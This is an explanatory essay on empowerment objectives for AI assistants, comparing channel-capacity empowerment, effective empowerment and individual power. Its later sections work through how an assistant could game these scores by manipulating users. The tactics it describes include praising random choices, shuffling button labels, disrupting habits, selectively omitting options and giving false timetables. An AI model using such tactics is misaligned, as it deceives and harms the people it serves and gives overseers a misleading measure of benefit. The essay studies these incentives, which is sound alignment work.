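# How an AI assistant could raise its estimate of a person's empowerment by changing what the person notices, believes and does

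## How an assistant can score a person's power to act

In artificial intelligence research, empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next. *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) introduced it as a general-purpose drive for animals and robots to prefer situations that leave more options open, other things being equal. Later researchers proposed an assistant, an AI system that acts alongside a person and is trained or programmed to raise a score of that person's power to act rather than its own. The assistant might be a robot that clears obstacles, a program that shares the controls of a vehicle, or a language model that completes text.

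An assistant can't measure a person's power directly, so it has to compute an estimate. Some of the formulas use a human model, which is the assistant's internal description of how the person acts and what they believe. Because the assistant also influences those actions and beliefs, it could in principle raise the estimate by changing the person while their real power stays the same or even falls. The formula determines which changes to the person would raise the estimate.

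### Why reward power instead of inferred goals

The established way to build an assistant is goal inference, in which the system watches what a person does, estimates their goal and helps them reach it. This works well when the estimate is right. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, explain that it can go wrong when people don't act as the assistant's model expects, or when the true goal is missing from the assistant's list of candidate goals. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, add that people may not know their own goals, or may change them.

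Du and colleagues illustrate the problem with a robot that operates four doors, labelled A to D. The person wants to go through C. A robot that tries to infer this goal wrongly guesses B and opens that door. A robot that only tries to maximize the number of distinct places the person can reach opens both B and C, so the person can choose. Opening A or D as well would add nothing, because A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C.

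The simulated version uses a grid with heavy blocks that the assistant can move but the person cannot. An assistant that tries to infer the person's goal sometimes gets it wrong and pushes a block onto the square the person is heading for. The person then stops beside the block, which gives the assistant no further evidence about the goal, and both wait until the trial ends after 1,000 steps. An assistant that values the person's freedom of movement has a reason to move the block again, because a person next to a block can reach fewer squares.

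There is also an argument from autonomy. If heavy objects block a hallway, a robot can carry the person past them or move the objects and let the person walk. Both get the person to the far end, but only in the latter case does the person remain the one doing it. Du and colleagues favour clearing the path, and they write the preference into the reward for reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward:

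reward = task reward + c × (assistant's estimate of the person's empowerment)

The task reward covers general requirements that have nothing to do with the person's particular goal, such as a robot not colliding with things. The weight c is zero or positive and sets how much the person's power counts relative to those requirements. The assistant only estimates that power. In the block world, it sampled 1,000 trajectories from the current position and took the logarithm of the number of distinct arrangements in which the person and the blocks ended up. For continuous movement, where counting distinct states makes little sense, Du and colleagues instead used the variance of the final positions over a set of random trial runs, which takes less computation.

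According to *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), the appeal of maximising such a score is that an assistant should help people reach as many future states as possible without having to work out which one they want. But Du and colleagues regard goal inference as the better method when the list of candidate goals is short and correct, and they suggest combining the two methods.

Myers and colleagues, who support the approach, raise a harder objection. People use up options on purpose, and a score based on options counts this as a loss. For example, a family that has a child can choose among far fewer holidays, but nobody wants an assistant that discourages families from having children for that reason. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) adopt the working hypothesis that an assistant with no idea of people's goals could still be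 safe and useful. They also sketch a compromise in which the assistant gradually gives more weight to the goals a person seems to hold.

### Policies, entropy and mutual information

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, suppose a panel has four buttons, each of which reliably produces a different drink. A person who wants tea presses the tea button with probability 0.91 and, through slips or inattention, each of the other three with probability 0.03. Those four probabilities are the person's policy at the panel while they want tea.

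Entropy measures uncertainty about something that can turn out in several ways. For a variable X whose possible values x have probabilities p(x), it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and four equally likely outcomes have 2. For the tea drinker the sum has one term for the intended button and three for the slips: 0.91 × 0.136 + 3 × 0.03 × 5.059, or about 0.58 bits. That is low because anyone who knows the person wants tea can predict most presses.

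Mutual information measures how much one variable tells about another:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

The last term is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after learning X. Let X be the button pressed and Y the drink. On the working panel, the button determines the drink, so no uncertainty remains and the mutual information equals the entropy of the drink. On a broken panel that always serves tea, there is no uncertainty about the drink to begin with, so the mutual information is zero. It is also zero on a panel that serves drinks at random, because although the drinks vary, the button doesn't affect them.

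So mutual information depends on both the machine and how often the person presses each button. Two of the scores below differ only in where those frequencies come from.

### Channel-capacity empowerment

Klyubin and colleagues took their definition from the theory of communication. They treat the agent's actions as a message sent, its later sensor readings as the message received, and the world in between as a noisy channel. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, the largest mutual information that any way of choosing actions could create. For a sequence of n actions starting at time t, written Aⁿ, and the sensor reading S that follows,

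empowerment = max over p(aⁿ) of I(Aⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ)

where p(aⁿ) ranges over every possible distribution of action sequences. The score is zero when nothing the agent does makes a difference it can perceive. Actions with identical effects count as one action.

In the original version, the outcome is only what the agent itself senses. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a neurosurgeon who can see that a person is able to make a particular neuron fire. If the person never perceives the result, directly or indirectly, they will never know they have this control, and the definition does not count it. Work on assistants usually replaces what the agent senses with the state of the world as the assistant describes it, so influence the person cannot perceive may add to the score.

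On the button panel, the maximising distribution gives each button equal probability. The drink then has 2 bits of entropy, and knowing which button was pressed removes all of it, so the capacity is 2 bits. This calculation doesn't use the person's accuracy of 0.91, so a person who fumbled half their presses would also have a capacity of 2 bits, provided that the four buttons still worked. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, stress that the maximising distribution is used to score a situation, not to predict what the person will do.

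Capacity doesn't depend on the person's goals either, so maximising it can leave the person unable to reach any of them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a world with four possible goals, a board of seven switches and three time steps. Under one robot policy, the switches work but every route to a goal is blocked. At each step the person can flip one switch or leave the board alone, which gives eight options, or 3 bits, and 9 bits over three steps. Under the other policy, the switches are dead and the person can reach any of the four goals for certain, but can bring about only 13 distinguishable courses of events, so the capacity is log₂ 13, or about 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximised capacity would choose the first policy, under which the person can't reach any goal. The example is artificial, but as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues put it, people care whether a room is clean and not where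 each dust particle lies, so most of the influence a person could have in a rich world is over things nobody has a goal about.

### Effective empowerment

Myers and colleagues keep the mutual information and drop the maximum. Their score, effective empowerment, uses the policy the person actually follows. At time t the person is in state sₜ and takes action aₜ, and the quantity of interest is

I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ)

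where s⁺ is a later state, drawn a random number of steps ahead. A parameter γ between 0 and 1 controls how far ahead: at γ = 0 it is always the very next state, and values near 1 reach into the distant future. The full objective adds these terms up along the way,

effective empowerment = expected value of Σ γᵗ I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ)

with the expectation taken over the situations that the person's policy and the assistant's policy jointly lead to. The sum gives the assistant a reason to steer towards situations in which the person's actions will matter later, even if they matter little now.

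One practical reason for dropping the maximum is that data from an interaction show what the person does and what follows, but not what a cleverer way of acting could have produced. To estimate the score, Myers and colleagues train one set of learned representations to predict later states from the situation and the person's and the assistant's actions, and another to predict them without the person's action. The gap between the two predictions indicates how much the person's action contributed. Another reason for dropping the maximum is that the person's actual behaviour gives some evidence of which states are useful to them, and an assistant has less reason to increase influence the person doesn't use.

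On the button panel with γ = 0, the score is the mutual information between the press and the drink under the person's actual policy. Since the press determines the drink, this equals the entropy of the presses, which is 0.58 bits while the person has one settled goal. This is below the panel's capacity of 2 bits because the person's presses hardly vary. They have lost nothing, since they still get their tea 91 times in 100. A person pressing at random would score higher because their presses would vary more.

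Effective empowerment also depends on whether the person's goal is settled. If the person wants each drink equally often, and the policy in the formula averages over these occasions, each button has a probability of one quarter. Effective empowerment then rises to 2 bits, even though the person's skill has not changed. The policy of Myers and colleagues takes the situation as input, with no separate entry for the goal, so the result depends on which occasions are combined in the data.

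*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the γ = 0 version to a language model that suggests text. The mutual information between an action and what follows cannot exceed the entropy of the action, so the entropy of what the person would write next is an upper bound on the score. On the button panel, the score equals this bound. Computing that entropy would require the person's true policy, which nobody has, so the paper uses another pre-trained language model's predictions of what the person would type as its human model. The assistant learns to write the text that is predictable under that model and leaves the less predictable choices to the person.

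### Individual power

Heitzig and Potham object that capacity has no clear meaning in terms of attaining goals, which they consider a central part of power. Their framework starts from goals, defining each as a set of states of the world that the person attains once the world is in one of them. The assistant goes through a list of possible goals and estimates how likely the person would be to attain each one if they tried. It does this without knowing or guessing which goal the person holds.

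That "if" requires a goal-conditioned policy, a policy that says how the person would act if they held a given goal. With it the assistant computes the person's capability C for goal g in state s:

C(s, g) = 1 if s already belongs to g

C(s, g) = 0 if s is a final state outside g

C(s, g) = γ × (expected value of C(s′, g)) in all other cases

Here s′ is the next state, and the expectation is taken over the person's choices when pursuing g, the behaviour of other people, and the assistant's own policy. The discount γ, slightly below 1, makes a goal count for less the longer it takes. It has a different role from the γ in effective empowerment. The assistant calculates capability backwards from the end. With γ = 0.9, a goal the person is certain to attain in three steps has a capability of 0.9³, or about 0.73.

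Individual power combines the capabilities for all the goals on the list:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

A person who can attain any one of k goals with certainty and without delay has log₂ k bits. The exponent ζ (zeta) is the reliability parameter, and raising it reduces the weight of uncertain goals relative to certain ones. For example, suppose one person can attain either of two goals with certainty, and another has a 50% chance of attaining each of four. With ζ = 1, both sums equal 2 and both people have 1 bit. With ζ = 2, the first person still has 1 bit, but the second person's sum falls to 4 × 0.25 = 1, which gives 0 bits.

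Heitzig and Potham derive this form from a list of axioms, including that adding an unattainable goal must not change the score and that reliable attainment is worth more than uncertain attainment. The axioms require only that ζ be greater than 1, but Heitzig and Potham argue for ζ = 2 on grounds of symmetry. A person who fully controls k outcomes scores log₂ k bits. If each outcome instead occurs with probability 1/k whatever the person does, the score is (1 − ζ) log₂ k, which equals −log₂ k only when ζ = 2. A designer who doesn't value this symmetry could choose another exponent without breaking any axiom.

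The goal-conditioned policy still needs content. A common choice is the Boltzmann rule, under which better actions are exponentially more likely:

probability of action a = exp(β Q(a)) / Σ exp(β Q(b))

Q(a) is how well action a serves the goal, the sum runs over all available actions b, and β (beta) is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they pick the best action more reliably. If the intended button has a value of 1 and the other three have a value of 0, the person presses the intended button with probability exp(β) / (exp(β) + 3). This probability is 0.91 when exp(β) ≈ 30.3, so the tea drinker in the example is a Boltzmann chooser with β ≈ 3.41.

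The values Q need not be accurate. In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham sketch a human model in which the person acts partly from habit and partly by the Boltzmann rule. In this model, Q reflects what the person believes others will do, including social norms. The person's beliefs about the assistant depend on what it has committed itself to. The calculation therefore uses the person's beliefs to predict which action they choose, and the assistant's own model of the world to predict what that action leads to.

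On the button panel, each of the four drinks is a possible goal, and the person has a 0.91 probability of getting whichever one they pursue. With a single step and no discount, the sum is 4 × 0.91² = 3.31, and individual power with ζ = 2 is log₂ 3.31, or about 1.73 bits. If β dropped from 3.41 to 2 and the buttons stayed the same, the person would press the intended button only 71% of the time, and their individual power would fall to about 1.02 bits.

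Heitzig and Potham normally require every state, including the starting one, to belong to some goal, which keeps individual power from going negative. They drop this requirement when they compare their score with capacity. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also drop it and allow calculations without a discount. The score of 1.73 bits follows that practice. Counting the starting state as a fifth goal, already attained, would add 1 to the sum and raise the score to 2.11 bits.

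For one-shot choices like this one, Heitzig and Potham prove that individual power with ζ = 1 is at least as large as capacity if the person is fully rational. The tea drinker is not fully rational, and their individual power with ζ = 1 is 1.86 bits, compared with a capacity of 2 bits. The 0.14-bit difference comes from the mistakes expected under the assistant's human model.

Heitzig and Potham combine the individual power scores of everyone affected, giving extra weight to those with the least power, and then combine the results over time and across uncertain futures. Each step is strictly increasing, so if one person's score rises and nothing else changes, the total that guides the assistant also rises.

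Myers and colleagues also use the Boltzmann rule to argue that effective empowerment serves people's ends. They assume a person who follows the rule with a fixed β, possible reward functions spread evenly over the states of the world, and an environment in which every state is reachable in the long run. For γ close enough to 1, the square root of effective empowerment is then at most β/e times the average reward the person collects, where e is about 2.718. A high score therefore guarantees a minimum average reward. This guarantee applies to long horizons, so it doesn't cover the one-step button panel.

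The human model contributes something different to each score:

| Score | What it takes from the human model | Four-button panel |
|---|---|---|
| Channel-capacity empowerment | Nothing beyond the set of actions open to the person | 2 bits |
| Effective empowerment | The policy the person actually follows | 0.58 bits (one settled goal, next state only) |
| Individual power | A goal-conditioned policy, including the person's reliability (β) and beliefs | 1.73 bits (ζ = 2, one step, no discount) |

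## Options that exist, options a person notices and options the model credits

The person at the button panel could see all four buttons, but in ordinary life people often overlook things they could do. An assistant's description of their options may differ both from the options that exist and from the ones they have in mind. Existing options are the things the person could do. Noticed options are the existing options that the person is aware of and considers. Credited options are the ones that add to the score, given the human model.

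Suppose a person wants to get home from work. They can walk, take the train, or take the number 14 bus, which stops behind the office but which they have never heard of. The assistant computes individual power from a list of goals, with one entry for getting home by each route. In its human model, people know every line on the timetable, but the timetable is old and still includes a tram that the city has closed. The model also predicts that the person will usually miss their train connection, although they make it every day.

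| Route | Exists | Noticed | Chance of success in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Train | Yes | Yes | 0.1 |
| Number 14 bus | Yes | No | 1 |
| Tram | No | No | 1 |

With ζ = 2 and no discount, the sum is 1 + 0.01 + 1 + 1 = 3.01, so individual power is about 1.59 bits. A model that matched the person's real knowledge and skill would give full credit for walking and the train and none for the bus and the tram, so individual power would be 1 bit. If the person had some chance of discovering the bus, an accurate model would include that chance. Three routes get full credit and three routes exist, so a check on the total wouldn't reveal that they aren't the same three.

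The options that count also depend on how empowerment is scored. Channel-capacity empowerment counts the bus if it is on the list of possible actions, even if the person has never heard of it. But if the assistant describes the result of every journey only as "at home", all the routes count as one option. Effective empowerment gives no credit for the choice of route to someone who knows they could walk but takes the train every evening, because their behaviour never varies.

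### Why choices don't reveal what a person has noticed

An assistant that watches the person go home can see that they never take the bus, but not whether they dislike the bus or don't know about it. Mentioning the bus would help only if they don't know. Economists have studied this problem using consideration sets, the options a person takes into account. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) describes a firm whose product sells badly. Customers may think little of the product or may never have noticed it, and the firm needs a different strategy in each case.

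We can't infer a person's preferences from their choices without some assumption about attention, because they may have overlooked everything except what they chose. This is true even if their choices are consistent. Masatlioglu and colleagues point out that a person who knows every option and always picks their favourite can behave exactly like a person who notices only the option they pick.

Their solution is to assume that removing an option the person hasn't noticed doesn't change which options they do notice. This is plausible for someone who is unaware of the option, or who only looks at the first page of search results. Under this assumption, if removing an option the person didn't choose changes what they choose, they must have noticed the removed option and preferred their original choice to it.

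One of the paper's abstract examples translates into routes home. With all three routes open, the person takes the train. They also take the train when the bus is cancelled, and they walk when the train is cancelled. But when the footpath is closed, they take the bus. Closing the footpath changed their choice, so they had been considering walking, and they prefer the train to it. Their choices don't show how much they like the bus. They may like it best and notice it only when the detour around the closed path takes them past the stop. Or they may like it least and take it that day only because they assume the closure also cuts off the station and don't think of the train. Both explanations fit every observation, but the person would be glad to hear about the bus only if the first is true.

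Manzini and Mariotti (2012), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, infer more from choices by using their frequencies. In their model, the person notices each option with a fixed probability and takes the best option they notice. If they notice none, they fall back on a default, which here could be walking. Suppose that over many evenings the person takes the train 72% of the time, takes the bus 20% of the time and walks the remaining 8%. These frequencies would result if the person prefers the bus but notices it on only 20% of evenings, while noticing the train on 90%. They would also result if the person prefers the train, notices it on 72% of evenings and notices the bus on about 71%.

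Cancelling the bus for a while would tell them apart. If the person prefers the bus, train journeys rise to 90%, because they no longer take the bus when they notice both. If they prefer the train, train journeys stay at 72%, because they already took the train whenever they noticed it. Manzini and Mariotti prove that with enough variation of this kind, the frequencies determine both the preferences and the probabilities of noticing. The proof requires that the probability of noticing an option doesn't depend on what else is available. If it can depend on that in any way, the model fits any data, so nobody can test it. An assistant often decides which options appear on a screen and in what order, so this requirement is least likely to hold where the assistant has the most influence.

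Observing how people respond to price changes doesn't replace observing how they respond when options are added or removed. Allen (2024), in *Exogenous Consideration and Extended Random Utility*, proves that when prices vary only within a limited range, a model in which people consider every option can explain their choices as well as one in which they overlook some. Someone who never takes a free bus may not know about it or may dislike it intensely. The largest share of people who choose an option at any observed price is a lower limit on the share who notice it, but the true share could be anything up to 100%. The benefit of making people notice the option is even less certain, because those who overlook it might value it enormously. Allen finds that the choices are compatible with any benefit from zero upwards.

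Other data can narrow this down, such as choices from menus that vary, or something that affects attention without affecting value, like a poster at only one of the office's exits. Researchers can also assume that what people notice is unrelated to what they like. An assistant could ask, "Do you know about the number 14 bus?" But the question tells a person who didn't know about the bus that it exists, which changes the knowledge the assistant was trying to measure.

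A person's beliefs also affect which options they notice. In *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets and Stochastic Choice*, people decide what to look into based on their prior beliefs and the effort of paying attention, and they typically don't consider many of the options. An assistant that convinced someone that the city's buses are slow might therefore stop them from checking the timetable.

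### The four premises of the gaming argument

Gaming the score means raising it without raising the person's real power to get what they might want. The argument that an assistant could do this by influencing the person has four premises, and they hold to different degrees for the three scores.

| Premise | Channel-capacity empowerment | Effective empowerment | Individual power |
|---|---|---|---|
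| 1. The score depends on the human model | Only on the list of actions open to the person | Yes | Yes |
| 2. The assistant's acts change the person's behaviour or what the model sees | Yes, but behaviour doesn't enter the score | Yes | Yes, if the description of the situation records what the assistant has said or shown |
| 3. The assistant's reward includes score gained that way | No | Yes | Yes |
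| 4. Some of these changes raise the score without raising real power | Not by changing how the person acts | Yes, even with an accurate model | Yes, if the model or the list of goals is wrong; open to dispute if both are right |

Channel-capacity empowerment is the measure least exposed to changes in what a person notices, believes and does. It doesn't depend on how the person behaves, so persuading or confusing them leaves it unchanged. But if an assistant learned the list of possible actions by watching people, their behaviour would affect the score. Changes to the world can also raise the score while leaving every goal out of reach, as in the example with the seven switches.

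For effective empowerment, the first premise needs explaining, because *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* describes its method as not assuming a human model. Myers and colleagues mean that they don't assume the person is maximising some reward. The assistant's predictions still come from data on how the person behaves, so they change when the behaviour does. In their set-up, the person's and the assistant's policies also develop together, so the assistant isn't measuring fixed habits. The fourth premise holds even if every prediction is accurate. A tea drinker who began pressing buttons at random really would score higher, but would get tea only 25% of the time.

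Individual power depends most explicitly on the human model, because its formula contains a goal-conditioned policy. Heitzig and Potham specify that this policy responds to the current situation, which the assistant's earlier acts helped create, and not directly to the assistant's policy, which people can't observe. If the assistant tells the person about the bus and the description of the situation includes this, the model can predict different behaviour from then on. If the description leaves out people's knowledge and beliefs, the assistant's words can change these without changing the score.

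Whether the fourth premise holds for individual power depends on how accurate the model is. With an accurate model and a complete list of goals, a higher score means the person would attain more of those goals, or attain them more reliably. Even then, Heitzig and Potham expect that an assistant might give people false beliefs about each other's behaviour in situations where correct beliefs would lead to worse results for everyone. They leave open whether this is undesirable, since it happens only when it raises total power as their formula measures it. Someone who thinks being deceived is itself a loss of power would say the formula omits that loss.

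A causal influence diagram makes the third premise more precise. It has arrows from causes to effects, with some points standing for the system's decisions and others for its reward. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses these diagrams to define when a system has an incentive to influence something: a path must lead from the system's decisions, through that thing, to its reward. For the person going home, the path runs from the assistant's message to the person's beliefs, then to their predicted choice of route, and then to the score. The assistant may not use this path. Its training may be too short for it to discover the path, or it may have too little effect on the person for the attempt to be worthwhile. The paper adds that optimising over a longer period gives a system more opportunities to change people, because some changes take many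 steps.

A score can also rise when the assistant hasn't influenced the person and the person has gained no real power. Suppose the assistant persuades the bus company to send a second line past the office. The human model assumes that people know every line, so the score goes up, but the person has heard of neither bus and goes home as before. Heitzig and Potham warn of actions that only seem empowering because the model is wrong or the formula misses some aspect of power. They also worry that training could produce a human model that is convenient rather than accurate, which they call "wishful thinking". Rules that restrict influence over people wouldn't prevent such errors.

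### Informing and manipulating

Some influence is acceptable. Telling the person about the number 14 bus changes their beliefs, the options they notice and perhaps their behaviour, and it increases their real power. A rule against all influence would forbid this. A narrower rule would have to distinguish informing a person from manipulating them.

Steven Byrnes, in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, argues that the everyday distinction between actions that come from a person and actions that come from outside is incoherent, because every desire has earlier causes, including upbringing, hunger and what other people have said. According to him, people intuitively think of a person's will as something that causes actions but has no causes of its own, and they say that someone has been manipulated when an action seems to come from another person's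 will. For example, if Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, people see the press as Bob's doing. The better an AI system can predict how someone will respond to each possible sentence, the less sense this distinction makes. Byrnes adds that people call the same kind of influence "counsel" when they approve of it and "manipulation" when they don't.

He then looks for a more exact definition and rejects each candidate. A system could try to leave people wanting what they would have wanted if it had done nothing, but plain facts also change what people want. It could be indifferent to what people end up believing, but then it couldn't teach well, because a good teacher notices confusion and tries to correct it. Asking whether people approve in hindsight fails because a brainwashed person approves of having been brainwashed. His current guess is that no definition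 exists that would be useful for designing the kind of AI he studies, a future system that resembles the human brain and pursues goals of its own.

One reply under the essay objects that deception, at least, needs no theory of free will. One party only has to make statements that predictably give another party false beliefs, which the other then acts on in a way that serves the first party's preferences. Byrnes answers that he discussed free will only to raise the possibility that no definition exists, and that his case depends on the failure of the candidate definitions. That seems right, and it also limits his conclusion. The candidates fail as complete definitions that a very capable system couldn't get around, but a criterion can fail in that way and still sort many ordinary cases correctly.

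Carroll and colleagues consider incentives, intent, covertness and harm as possible criteria for manipulation, and discuss how manipulation relates to truth. Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. They think it is probably necessary for manipulation, because someone who knows about the influence and agrees to it has been persuaded rather than manipulated. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation by an AI system as covertly steering a user towards an objective that is hidden from them. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) gives guilt trips as a problem case for the covertness criterion, since a person may see that someone is trying to make them feel guilty and still give in.

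Suppose the assistant truthfully tells a person that the bus runs every 30 minutes. The person can see that this is a suggestion and would probably be glad of it later. The assistant may still have an incentive to say it, because the score can rise when the person learns of a new route. So an incentive alone doesn't make influence manipulative. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about software that chooses the order of mathematics exercises, which would be useless without an incentive to change what students believe. A true statement can also be manipulative. In their example, someone who wants to keep you off a plane tells you about real recent crashes. An assistant could likewise discourage a person from taking the train by mentioning only the days when it was late.

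Suppose the assistant says that the bus runs every 10 minutes. This is false and the person doesn't know it, so the criteria of truth and covertness both count against the statement. The definition in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* is less certain to rule it out, because if the assistant has openly announced that it aims to widen the person's options, its method is hidden but its objective isn't. Later approval is also an unreliable test here. A person who turns up at random will wait 15 minutes on average instead of the 5 they expected, and may be annoyed, but they may also find they love the bus and forgive the exaggeration. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people beforehand what influence they want and afterwards whether they approve of the change. Asking beforehand at least avoids the problem of the brainwashed person, and few people would agree in advance to be given a false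 timetable.

Silence is harder to judge, because an assistant that never mentions the bus has said nothing false. The person can't object to the omission or approve of it unless somebody else tells them about it. Carroll and colleagues describe a related case in which a person relies on a search engine for their options. The search engine could exert coercive power over them, which means restricting their acceptable choices to one, by hiding some results to serve its own objective. But no assistant can mention everything, and leaving out a bus that would be useless to the person helps them.

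It therefore matters why the assistant didn't mention the bus. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if it can be understood as planning how that behaviour will affect an objective. They describe tests that change the consequences of an action and check whether the system adapts. Here, a tester could change the human model so that mentioning the bus would raise the score. If the assistant then began to mention it, the earlier silence served the score. The tester would still have to find out whether the original model correctly predicted no benefit from the bus.

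The exaggerated timetable also shows that manipulation and gaming the score can each happen without the other. If the false timetable gets the person to try a bus that suits them, their real power may rise even though the assistant deceived them. If the bus company adds a second line that the person never hears about, the score rises for no good reason, though nobody has deceived anyone. A commenter replying under Byrnes's essay accepts the first possibility, conceding that an AI optimising for people's empowerment could find that manipulating them is the best way to increase their long-term potential. The commenter is apparently Jacob Cannell, who has argued for building AI around human empowerment.

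## Raising the score by making a person act more randomly

Actions that everyone could have predicted add nothing to a person's effective empowerment score. An assistant could therefore raise the score by making the person less predictable, even if their habits serve them well.

### Why a predictable person limits the score

Mutual information is symmetric, so we can calculate it from either end. One way is to ask how much the action reduces uncertainty about the outcome. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, also writes it the other way round, starting from uncertainty about the action:

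I(A; S′ | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S′, s)

Here H(A | s) is an observer's uncertainty about what the person will do in situation s, and the subtracted term is the uncertainty that remains once the observer has seen the result. With a finite list of actions, the subtracted term is never negative, so the score can't exceed H(A | s), the entropy of the person's actions. This limit holds even if S′ is a state in the distant future. Belikov writes about agents rewarded for their own influence, but the formula is the same no matter who acts.

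With four buttons, the entropy of a press is at most 2 bits. The tea drinker's presses have 0.58 bits, all from slips. If the tea drinker practised until they hit the tea button 99% of the time, their effective empowerment would fall to about 0.10 bits. An assistant rewarded according to this score would lose reward by teaching them to press accurately.

The limit works differently for continuous actions, such as turning a steering wheel, because the entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative and has no upper bound. Belikov points out that an agent can therefore raise its score by making larger movements. Suppose the outcome is the person's movement plus random noise, and both follow a bell curve. The mutual information is then ½ log₂(1 + r), where r is the variance of the movements divided by the variance of the noise. This gives 1 bit at r = 3 and 2 bits at r = 15, so an assistant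 that shares the controls of a vehicle could double the score by getting the driver to turn the wheel a little over twice as far. To prevent this, Belikov proposes restricting the range of the actions or how much they vary.

### The four buttons again

Suppose the person still wants tea every time, but their presses gradually become random. In the table, the person's choices follow the Boltzmann rule, and they would be equally inaccurate if they wanted another drink. As before, effective empowerment covers only the next drink, and individual power uses ζ = 2 with no discount.

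| Rationality parameter β | Gets tea | Channel capacity | Effective empowerment | Individual power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.41 | 91% | 2 bits | 0.58 bits | 1.73 bits |
| 2 | 71% | 2 bits | 1.32 bits | 1.02 bits |
| 1 | 48% | 2 bits | 1.83 bits | −0.15 bits |
| 0 | 25% | 2 bits | 2 bits | −2 bits |

Capacity stays the same because the buttons still work. Effective empowerment more than triples, while the person's chance of getting tea falls to 25%. Individual power falls to log₂(4 × 0.25²) = −2 bits because the person now has a 25% chance of getting whichever drink they want. If the starting state counts as a fifth goal, individual power falls from 2.11 to 0.32 bits instead.

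This change affects individual power only if the human model reflects it. If the assistant keeps assuming β = 3.41, the score stays at 1.73 bits however erratic the person becomes, so the assistant neither gains nor loses by confusing them.

A purposeful person who wants each drink equally often also scores 2 bits, the same as someone who presses at random, but gets the drink they want 91% of the time rather than 25%. No amount of data about presses and drinks would distinguish the two unless the observer also knew what each person wanted on each occasion.

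### How an assistant could make people less predictable

An assistant could praise variety. Suppose a screen on the panel congratulates people whenever they choose a different drink from last time, and the tea drinker starts choosing at random to earn the praise. Effective empowerment rises by 1.42 bits. The person could still get tea 91% of the time if they cared enough about it, so their real power hasn't changed. If they come to enjoy the variety, no harm is done, but the score would rise by the same amount if they didn't.

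Moving the labels is more damaging, and whether it raises the score depends on whether the assistant's description of the situation includes them. Suppose the wiring stays fixed, the labels change places at random before every visit, and the person trusts the labels. They press the button marked "tea", which could be any of the four, and get tea 25% of the time. If the description includes the labels, the assistant can still predict most presses and the score stays at 0.58 bits. If it leaves them out, the presses look random and the score is 2 bits. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* warns of a similar weakness, that an agent able to restrict the information in its own observations may be able to exploit the reward.

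A complete description doesn't always prevent the problem. Suppose the assistant removes the labels and changes the wiring before every visit. The person can't learn which button gives tea, so they guess. If the description includes the wiring, each press determines the drink and no press is predictable, so the score is the full 2 bits even though the person doesn't know how to get the drink they want. If the assistant instead moves the buttons and labels together, the person reads the labels and gets tea as often as before. The score then stays at 0.58 bits with a complete description, and drops to zero if the description omits the arrangement.

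An assistant could also raise the score by disrupting habits. Many people press a familiar button without looking. If flashing a message just as they reached for it reduced their β from 3.41 to 2, the score would rise from 0.58 to 1.32 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe an assistive interface method by Reddy, Levine and Dragan that similarly assumes people give noisier commands when an interface is unintuitive. The method therefore adds a reward for commands that depend consistently on the situation, which random commands don't.

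These cases are invented, but the assistant wouldn't have to plan any of them. If an assistant that learns by trial and error sometimes praises variety, and the score is higher afterwards, training makes it praise variety more often.

### When random behaviour doesn't pay

Random actions raise the score only if they lead to outcomes the assistant can tell apart. Suppose three of the four buttons serve tea and the fourth serves coffee. A person pressing at random then has an effective empowerment of 0.81 bits, because three buttons have the same effect. If all four buttons served tea, the person's effective empowerment would be zero.

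Random actions can also mask one another. One of Belikov's examples works like a lamp with two switches, where flipping either switch changes whether the lamp is on. A person chooses whether to flip the first switch, then whether to flip the second, and sees the lamp only at the end. If they always leave the first switch alone, the lamp's final state reveals whether they flipped the second, which is worth 1 bit if that choice is random. If they also choose at random whether to flip the first switch, and the description doesn't include that choice, the lamp's final state gives no information about the second. The two choices together still determine the lamp's state, but a score calculated one action at a time doesn't capture this.

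Measuring empowerment over a longer horizon weakens the incentive when later actions erase the effects of earlier ones. Suppose the person uses the panel repeatedly and the description records only the latest drink. With γ = 0.9, effective empowerment compares each press with the drink an average of ten presses later, which usually depends on a later press. The tea drinker then scores about 0.013 bits per press and the random presser about 0.020. Switching to random pressing gains only about 0.08 bits even with the discounted value of all later presses included, compared with 1.42 bits when only the next drink counts. The effect of each press would last longer if it left a permanent mark, such as a line on a receipt.

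Acting randomly can also take away a person's later options. Suppose one of the three buttons the tea drinker doesn't want permanently jams the machine. A random presser hits it after four presses on average, and the tea drinker after about 33. If we score each press by its immediate result and count all presses equally, the random presser collects 4 × 2 = 8 bits and the tea drinker collects about 19. But if each press counts for only 90% as much as the one before, the random presser collects 6.2 bits and the tea drinker 4.6. An assistant that discounts the future that much would prefer random pressing, even though it breaks the machine sooner.

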